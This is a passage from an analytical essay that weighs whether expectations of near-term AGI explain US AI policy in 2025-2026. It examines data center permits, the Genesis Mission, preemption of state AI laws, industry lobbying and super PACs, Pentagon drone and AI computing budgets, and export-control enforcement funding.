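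In April 2025, with Biden's order still in force, Trump's Energy Department kept the target of having data centers operating on its land by the end of 2027 and named 16 possible sites. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project. The department chose four of the sites in July. But in his permit order that month, Trump set no date for any data center to open. He set deadlines only for administrative steps, such as ten days to list existing exemptions from environmental review and 180 days for guidance on reusing polluted land. He also asked for a general review of how construction over the next ten years would affect endangered species.

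Short deadlines for paperwork are weak evidence of motive, because Trump set them routinely. He gave officials 30 days to find policies that discouraged coal use and 20 days to make an initial decision on requests for exemption from the Endangered Species Act. The lack of an opening date for the data centers is slightly better evidence, because a president who thought the country had to have them by 2028 would probably have kept the date his own department was already using.

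### Electricity bills in 2026

By 2026 many voters blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, so the White House changed what it asked of technology companies. In January it joined several governors in urging PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants. Biden had written in his order that AI companies should pay for the power plants they needed so that other customers' bills wouldn't rise. Trump revoked that order, then adopted much the same principle six months later.

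Electoral pressure explains the change better than any view about AI. Congressional elections were ten months away, and opposition to data centers came from Republican areas as well as Democratic ones. Someone who believes in near-term AGI could accept making companies pay for new plants, since that doesn't necessarily slow construction, but the belief gives them no particular reason to want it.

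### The Genesis Mission

In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025), Trump called for a national AI effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the commission that advises Congress on China had asked for a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire AGI, so his wording might suggest that he had accepted its advice.

Trump created a program to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform and use AI on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical minerals. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Trump did not ask the department to build AGI, and he made the work depend on whatever money Congress provided.

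The official goal, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, is to double scientific productivity within a decade. That requires growth of about 7% a year:

2^(1/10) ≈ 1.072

This would be remarkable by past standards, but someone who expected AGI within five years would probably consider it unambitious. Machines that could do nearly all of a scientist's mental work should more than double the output of science well before 2035. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the program, calls it "a decade-long endeavor" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He sounded more hurried in April 2026, when he told an audience that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time" (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). He was talking about competition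 with China and a shortage of government supercomputers.

Some new money did follow, though far less than the comparison implies. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the department's total spending on AI:

| Fiscal year | AI spending |
|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $769 million |
| 2026, enacted | $889 million |
| 2027, requested | $1,969 million |

The request for 2027 rose sharply only because it included $1.2 billion for a new office for AI and quantum computing. Without that office, the request was $769 million, about 13% less than the year before. (The totals for 2026 and 2027 leave out one research agency whose AI budget was still undecided.) The administration also wanted to cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by $1.11 billion, almost as much as the new office would receive, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview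 of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Part of that cut may have been a transfer, because the new office would pay to run supercomputers at the national laboratories. Liu reports that Trump also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research behind today's AI, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost roughly 0.4% of American economic output a year, which today would be more than $100 billion. Trump was asking for about 1% of that amount. Such a small request shows that the comparison with the Manhattan Project was mostly rhetoric. It doesn't prove that he doubted AGI was near, because private companies now pay for most AI development.

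Energy politics affected the Department of Energy's AI budget. For 2027 the department asked for more money to apply AI to coal, oil and gas. It asked for none for the office that used to handle solar and wind, which had received $16 million for AI the year before. *DOE budget request keeps aim on 'Green New Scam'* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to redirect clean energy money while stressing the need to win the AI race.

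The larger sums in official announcements are hard to interpret. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted commitments from more than 15 agencies, but these included datasets and research facilities as well as awards. FedScoop reports another $2.5 billion from companies, in forms such as computing time and access to models. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Energy Department offered $293 million for research projects in March and announced $159 million in second-phase awards in October. Some of the $159 million may have come from the $293 million. According to Zhang, Gil disputes reports that his office diverted other research funds to the program.

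Congress resisted too. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion for the new office, FedScoop reports, and a Senate draft from November 2026 capped work on the program at about $468 million across three offices. The House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion instead of cutting it. Lawmakers may have doubted the program or wanted to protect laboratories in their own states. Either way, a Republican Congress didn't treat the program as a race the country had to win within a few years.

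The clearest sign of more ambitious thinking predates the program. In the 2025 tax law, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million for scientific AI models, which the department's budget justification describes as "self-improving". People who expect AGI soon often expect it to come from AI that improves itself, and someone who helped draft the law may have had that in mind. But the department presents the models as tools for scientific research, and $150 million would be a small budget for a serious attempt at AGI by any large AI company's standards.

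## Repealing federal AI rules and blocking state ones

President Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, on the same day he signed the order on data center permits. The plan called for fewer rules on AI itself. He had revoked the main federal rules six months earlier, and he later tried to stop the states from enforcing their own. A president might well do all this because he expected AGI soon and wanted the United States to build it first, because he disliked his predecessor's regulations, or because he listened to the companies that had to follow them.

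### From Biden's order to the fight over state laws

President Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry, to make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and signed a short replacement three days later. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the replacement a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy (Fortune, 2025), which it later released as the Action Plan.

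State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's tax bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

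On December 11 Trump bypassed Congress and told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program.

Colorado was an early target. In 2024 it had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would interpret existing federal law as overriding parts of laws like Colorado's. The White House had also asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome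 national standard", but Congress had not passed one by the end of November.

### The campaign promise

Trump began signaling that he would cancel Biden's order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to do so and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", as The Washington Times (2024) reports. This was six months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and 13 months before DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, so R1 can't have caused Trump's decision. Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right because Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

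In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The pledge appeared between promises to defend Bitcoin mining and to return astronauts to the Moon, and the passage on AI mentioned neither AGI nor China. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, thought the pledge was a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI policy by decree.

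The administration also cut rules unrelated to AI. Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, many about climate, immigration and diversity programs. Eleven days later he told agencies to find ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one. The ratio in his first term had been two to one, and in 2024 Republicans had promised to bring back that approach and loosen rules for cars and energy.

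The revocation also did little to speed up AI development. Biden's testing requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and few if any models had passed that threshold when Trump revoked it. Developers had to send the government their test results but didn't need its approval to release a model. Officials trying to reach AGI quickly would have gained more from Biden's order on data centers, which Trump left in force until July. His choice of which order to cancel on his first day fits his campaign promises better than a plan to build AGI.

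Party politics explains the campaign against state laws less well. Republicans usually defend the authority of the states, and many Republican governors opposed federal interference with state AI laws. Party politics does help explain the choice of Colorado. Trump complained in the December order that the state's law might force AI models to produce false results in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, which continued the dispute over "woke" AI from his election campaign. Complying with a law on hiring software would hardly delay the training of more powerful models.

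### What the companies asked for

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the Action Plan in March 2025. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found one in every policy proposal, including a request for more freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

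Trump's plan four months later discouraged state regulation and promised faster construction and more government purchases of AI, all of which OpenAI had wanted. The overlap is evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan, but some of it would have occurred anyway, because Trump had promised deregulation before OpenAI submitted anything. OpenAI more plausibly influenced the plan's position on state laws, which neither the platform nor Trump's Iowa pledge had mentioned.

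The industry had already fought one such state bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and OpenAI also opposed it. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that he was lobbying against a safety provision 15 months later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

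Trump's White House also hired from the industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a manager at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Sacks was a technology investor, and Trump's December order gave him a say in which state laws the task force should challenge. He and Krishnan both doubted that AGI was near. Neither Congress nor Republican governors had wanted to override the states, so lobbying and these advisers' views probably best explain why Trump did it by order.

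The best-known political spending came too late to explain most of this. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025, after the revocation, the Action Plan and the Senate vote. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later with money from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for both.

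| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on him slightly lower, at $21.3 million. He also found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, and many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats. Its 41 wins are therefore weak evidence of its influence. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

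The donors' overall political giving was larger. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Donors on that scale could expect the White House to listen to them in late 2025, even if their super PAC had not yet spent much.

### The China race as a lobbying argument

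Companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation long before AGI became a serious topic in Washington. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute traces the argument to the mid-2010s and finds it in campaigns against a federal privacy law and antitrust reform. This is good evidence that lobbyists would have used the same argument against AI rules even if nobody had expected AGI.

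*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values and rivalry with China, and a number of senators later made the same link. An IBM executive, for example, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This order suggests that the witnesses had some influence, though the senators may already have agreed with them. Responsible Statecraft reports that Andreessen has said policymakers who favor AI regulation change their minds when he brings up China. He had a stake in the outcome and may exaggerate his persuasiveness.

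Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case that the story of an AI race with China serves the AI companies. The Transformer article, published in 2026, was based on his then-forthcoming paper with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and another journalist. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to AGI is really between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar passage, which describes the race for global dominance as largely a fiction, promoted almost only in the West and often by people who profit from it.

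Part of this argument depends on whether China is pursuing AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In its latest five-year plan, China promises only to explore ways of developing AGI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build it, and the government could change its strategy if the technology starts to look decisive.

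Even if the research is right about China, Americans who talk about a race may still sincerely believe there is one. Transformer's article acknowledges that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Its evidence that companies used the race argument is also clearer than its evidence that officials acted because of it.

### The sincere argument for racing

Axios attributes Washington's lack of interest in regulating AI to a theory about why the US must beat China to superhuman intelligence. According to this theory, China has talent, money and political will, and lacks mainly the best chips. If it gained a decisive lead in AI, American economic and military power would collapse, perhaps along with liberal democracy. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose safety rules even without a financial stake in AI. To them, a testing requirement that delays American developers by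 six months looks reckless if the American lead is only about six months and China imposes no such delay.

The argument depends on how much a rule delays developers. It is a strong objection to a long licensing process but a weak one to requiring developers to send the government test results, which takes little extra time if they run the tests anyway. It is also no reason to prefer deregulation over slowing China down. Amodei has warned that China could surpass America militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants chip controls to protect America's lead and safety rules to reduce the danger from AI.

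On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and three days later he signed the order against state AI laws. Someone worried mainly about reaching AGI before China would hardly have given up some of the US lead in chips the same week he tried to prevent whatever delay Colorado's law might have caused. The two decisions make more sense together if winning means, as Sacks put it on his podcast, that "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack".

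In the Action Plan, the administration compared the contest to the space race and wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line quoted by Lawfare. Lawfare objects that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. A believer in AGI would say that AGI is the finish line, but the plan doesn't mention AGI. Senator Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium. He also put beating China ahead of regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), a position that doesn't require a forecast of AGI either.

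### Why the belief can support either side

The expectation of AGI within a few years makes both losing the race and losing control of the technology more urgent. Suppose that two officials each expect AGI in three years and want the United States to get there first with a system that stays under control. They are considering a safety testing law. If the two goals are independent, the chance of achieving both is:

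chance of success = chance of being first × chance of keeping control

The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Without the law | With the law | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.64 | Oppose it |
| Second official | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62 | Support it |

Two officials could vote differently on a law regulating AI even if they agree about when AGI will arrive and how likely America is to build it first without the law. They might disagree about how dangerous AGI is and how much the law would slow developers. We can therefore infer little about an official's timeline from his vote, or the reverse.

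Ben Buchanan and Vice President JD Vance come close to being a real example of two officials who took near-term AGI seriously but drew different conclusions about policy. Buchanan defended the Biden administration's work on safety. He told Ezra Klein that the right safety measures can speed up a technology, as when better brakes and signals let early trains run faster. In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That February, he had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

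Vance is an imperfect example because he may have read the scenario without believing it. In the same interview, he said he expected AI to raise workers' productivity more often than it replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines will soon be able to do nearly all mental work.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AGI or something like it very soon, yet Brockman and Amodei gave money to super PACs on opposite sides. Their beliefs may explain why they care so much about AI policy, and perhaps why they gave so much, but not why they chose different sides.

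### The Senate vote as evidence

Most opponents of the moratorium gave reasons unrelated to AGI. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders defending states' right to protect their citizens. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety online and about her state's law against imitating musicians with AI. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned it within about a day, saying it could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. She then joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole provision.

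Some critics objected to the moratorium because of what AI might become. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, objected that it violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Amodei made the argument most directly in a New York Times essay that June. He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years, so he thought a ten-year ban on state action, with no federal law in place, was far too long.

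The lopsided vote shows that the moratorium had become indefensible, but not that 99 senators opposed overriding state laws. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little reason to go on record for a provision that was about to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Concerns about states' rights and child safety were probably enough to defeat the moratorium, so the vote provides almost no evidence of what senators expected from AI.

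The ten-year term is better evidence about the moratorium's supporters. Cruz compared it to the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998, so he was treating AI as another promising industry that needed room to grow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly argued that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost entirely through extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and neither argument depends on AGI.

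### Concern about advanced AI in the 2026 bills

Concern about much more powerful AI is easier to find in the bills Congress considered in 2026, where it mostly led to more regulation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

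Fiefia thought states should deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November. Someone who fears AGI may therefore support federal preemption to get one strict national law, which is another reason that support for preemption is poor evidence of motive.

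The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began to rewrite it so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

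That provision is the clearest sign in this dispute that a legislator was planning for something like AGI, since it concerns AI that improves itself. She may also have been responding to the year's AI-enabled cyberattacks, or to voters, two-thirds of whom said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

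## What the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and export enforcement were given to spend

Budgets can show priorities that speeches don't, because the Pentagon can't spend the same money on both AI computing and submarines or barracks. The two main explanations of AI policy predict different budgets.

Ordinary military competition with China should lead to spending on autonomous weapons, defenses against them, and wartime supply lines for them. Officials who expected AGI within five years should also have wanted to fund frontier models, secure computing, the protection of model weights and the enforcement of chip controls.

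Published budgets are an incomplete record for both the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The intelligence agencies disclose little beyond yearly totals, about $106 billion for fiscal 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI. The Pentagon starts planning its request well over a year before the fiscal year begins in October, so a change of mind about AGI in early 2025 might not affect its request until fiscal 2027.

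### Requests and enacted sums, 2022 to 2027

In the table, "requested" means an administration asked Congress for the money, and "enacted" means Congress provided it. The most recent Pentagon figures come from the *Overview* (2026) of the Department of War, a second name Trump gave the Defense Department in 2025. The latest BIS totals come from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and most of the older figures come from the departments' budget documents and announcements. The programs counted in a column change from year to year, so the table is a better guide to priorities than to growth rates. Dashes mark years without a comparable figure.

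| Fiscal year | Drones and autonomy | Pentagon AI, including frontier models | BIS | Federal body that tests AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | $874 million requested | $141 million enacted | Did not exist |
| 2023 | — | — | $191 million enacted | Did not exist |
| 2024 | About $500 million for the Replicator drone program, enacted or moved from other accounts | $1.8 billion requested | $191 million enacted | Up to $10 million enacted |
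| 2025 | $500 million requested for Replicator | $1.8 billion requested; contracts with four labs worth up to $800 million | $191 million enacted | About $48 million requested |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion requested for all autonomous systems; $225.9 million for the Pentagon's new drone group | — | $235 million enacted, including $122 million for enforcement | Up to $10 million enacted |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion requested for the drone group | $58.5 billion requested for AI and command systems | $450 million requested, including $301 million for enforcement | — |

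### Drones and their supply lines

Ordinary military competition explains the drone money well. The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones against China, according to Defense One (2026). Members of Congress criticized its slow progress, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the group as a little-known office that works with American commandos. Its budget would grow about 240-fold in one year.

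Most of that money would pay for hardware and for getting it to the battlefield. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides up $53.6 billion of it:

| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms | $13.5 billion |
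| Software and testing that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | $4.3 billion |

Only the fourth item, about 8% of the total, depends heavily on further progress in AI. The Pentagon said it was applying lessons from recent conflicts, in which cheap drones had already proved effective. The Department of War's budget briefing, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Officials who expected AGI within five years would probably have described AI that way instead.

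The tax and spending law of July 2025 already included $15 billion to bring low-cost weapons into production, according to Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*. AI was one of several technologies this money could support.

### The request for an AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI and command systems in 2027 is the best budget evidence for the AGI explanation. It is slightly larger than the request for the drone group. Of that $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion would go toward an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centers, shared by the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Most of the remaining $12.5 billion would go toward building AI into existing systems, research, and command software such as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets.

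A believer in near-term AGI would want secure computing under government control. The Pentagon also wrote that the country was changing its approach "to win the AI arms race". The request was sudden. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that one of the project's main purchasing lines had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

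But the planned uses are fairly ordinary. The Department of War describes a central site for training models, regional centers located with military commands, and containerized computers for use in the field. The regional centers and field computers would mostly run models that someone else had already built. The Pentagon's main complaint was that offices bought AI chips piecemeal, which wasted money. Either the compute-scaling belief or growing demand for AI tools across a department with millions of personnel would be enough to justify the project.

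The request for AI computing is also less striking beside the rest of the budget. Trump asked for 44% more defense money than Congress had provided for 2026, so officials had room for many large new programs. In the same part of the budget request, the Pentagon sought $48.7 billion for critical minerals and $47.0 billion for munitions, both slightly more than it sought for AI computing. It also sought $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other run-down facilities.

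The $46.0 billion depends entirely on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and none of it is in the regular defense budget. By September 3, 2026, Congress had passed neither that bill nor the regular defense spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The research service puts the AI Arsenal at $29.5 billion, perhaps because it leaves out construction and operating costs. The House and the relevant committees fully supported the regular request's $1.0 billion for the drone group.

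Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said the Pentagon had used the reconciliation request for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to commit the money. That freedom would suit a crash program to reach AGI, but officials who thought government-owned computing could decide a race within a few years were taking a large risk by leaving all its funding to a bill that might not pass. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials that their priorities belonged in the regular budget or an emergency supplement. The risk has since grown, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. About 98% of the drone group's money depends on the same bill, so the choice of bill doesn't show which program officials valued more.

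### Instructions and contracts for frontier models

President Biden gave agencies their most detailed instructions on frontier AI in a national security memorandum on October 24, 2024. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt the best models faster and to remove obstacles to buying them. He also made tracking foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority and named the AI Safety Institute as the industry's main government contact for testing.

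By late 2024, frontier models were already useful for writing code and sorting intelligence, which was reason enough to adopt them and keep rivals from stealing them. Someone who expected AGI soon would have wanted the same measures. Biden did not forecast AGI in the public part of the memorandum, though another part is classified. He couldn't appropriate money by memorandum, and he had only three months left in office to make agencies comply.

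Ben Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, thinks agencies were too slow to adopt frontier AI. He told ChinaTalk that many people at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies would answer that they had used AI for decades and had funded research on it in the 1980s. He wanted them to put each new model from Google or Anthropic to work quickly, including on classified networks, and to redesign their work around it. As a warning, he cited the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War but the Germans used more effectively in the Second.

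Buchanan's complaint suggests that the convictions of a few White House advisers did not spread to the agencies with the most money. It is weaker evidence that people in those agencies doubted AGI. He acknowledged that he had never worked in either place, and that caution is reasonable when mistakes can kill people. His tank analogy also applies to any important military technology.

The best-known purchases came under Trump. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after it had signed one with OpenAI. Each of the four was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes, including AI agents that could carry out military and administrative tasks. Actual payments could be much smaller. The Pentagon committed slightly less than $2 million when it signed OpenAI's contract.

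Trump's AI advisers publicly dismissed near-term AGI within weeks of these contracts, so the deals can be explained without belief in it. The Pentagon also split the money evenly among four competitors, as a customer comparing suppliers might. It now offers commercial models to its whole workforce through its GenAI.mil platform and suggests further AI investment in areas from autonomous weapons to military health care.

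Lobbying probably raised AI spending too. Transformer reports that the software company Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and that both won large contracts, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. In 2021 a national commission that included many people from the industry recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's requests slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, a much smaller increase than the commission recommended.

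### Enforcing the chip controls

Spending on export enforcement is a better test of whether belief in near-term AGI drove policy than spending on models. Officials who relied on chip controls to stop China from reaching AGI before the US needed people to enforce those controls, and chipmakers had little reason to fund enforcement.

Congress raised BIS's budget from $141 million in fiscal 2022 to $191 million in 2023, then left it there for two years, although Biden asked for roughly $30 million more each year. During that time his administration tightened the chip rules twice and wrote the worldwide diffusion rule, which gave BIS more to enforce. Buchanan called the bureau "chronically underfunded". The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had used the 2022 and 2023 increases mainly for controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine and for a new office on technology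 supply chains.

Trump asked for much more, requesting $303 million for fiscal 2026 while he was cutting many other agencies, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) would have nearly tripled funding for the defense-related part of export enforcement, from $54.7 million in 2024 to $158.1 million. The House committee's bill included the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but Congress provided $235 million, about two-fifths of the requested increase.

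Trump asked for $450 million for 2027. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin". He wanted to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

The Trump administration, whose advisers doubted near-term AGI, therefore made larger requests for enforcement funding than the Biden administration, which took near-term AGI more seriously. If belief in near-term AGI had determined enforcement budgets, we would expect the opposite. Biden's officials may have wanted more than they thought Congress would approve, but Trump showed in 2026 that a president could ask for much more and get at least some of it.

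The Trump administration's reasons were also more ordinary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said BIS had to stop companies from diverting chips to China and other adversaries, and that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The claim about fines is plausible, since Kessler reported $324 million in penalties for 2025, far more than the bureau's budget that year. His largest recent settlements were over chipmaking equipment and chip design software. He also asked for $20 million for the staff who prepare tariff cases. But concern about AI was part of the public case for the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to approve the increase, citing export controls on advanced chips and AI technology.

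A bigger budget doesn't guarantee better enforcement. The Wire China reported in 2025 that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department and that tens of thousands of license applications were pending. An administration in a hurry to deny China AGI would have tried to keep those specialists, whatever funding it requested from Congress the following year.

The federal body that tests AI models has received far less. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in late 2023, and Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 and again in fiscal 2026. Biden's request for about $48 million for fiscal 2025 suggests that his officials took dangerous capabilities seriously, but a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and so justify testing, without being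 close to AGI. The small sums Congress provided are also weak evidence of what it believed about AGI, because someone who expects AGI soon may want either more testing or less.

### Two official references to AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under its plan, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their orders the highest priority in defense supply chains.

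This is clearly not ordinary industrial policy. But the commission only advises Congress, and Congress has not created the program, so the program has no money or staff. The Genesis Mission was also presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project, but it did not adopt AGI as its goal.

Congress itself mentioned AGI a year later, in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, as well as what rival countries are doing and how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

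The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its other members are senior officials who already have full-time jobs. Congress gave it no budget or staff of its own. Putting such senior officials on it shows that lawmakers wanted the Pentagon's leaders to think about AGI. But a government might set up a committee like this, or a planning exercise like Sullivan's, for an event it considered possible but not probable. The committee also costs very little, so creating it doesn't show that Congress would have given up anything else to prepare for AGI.

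### Private spending on AI

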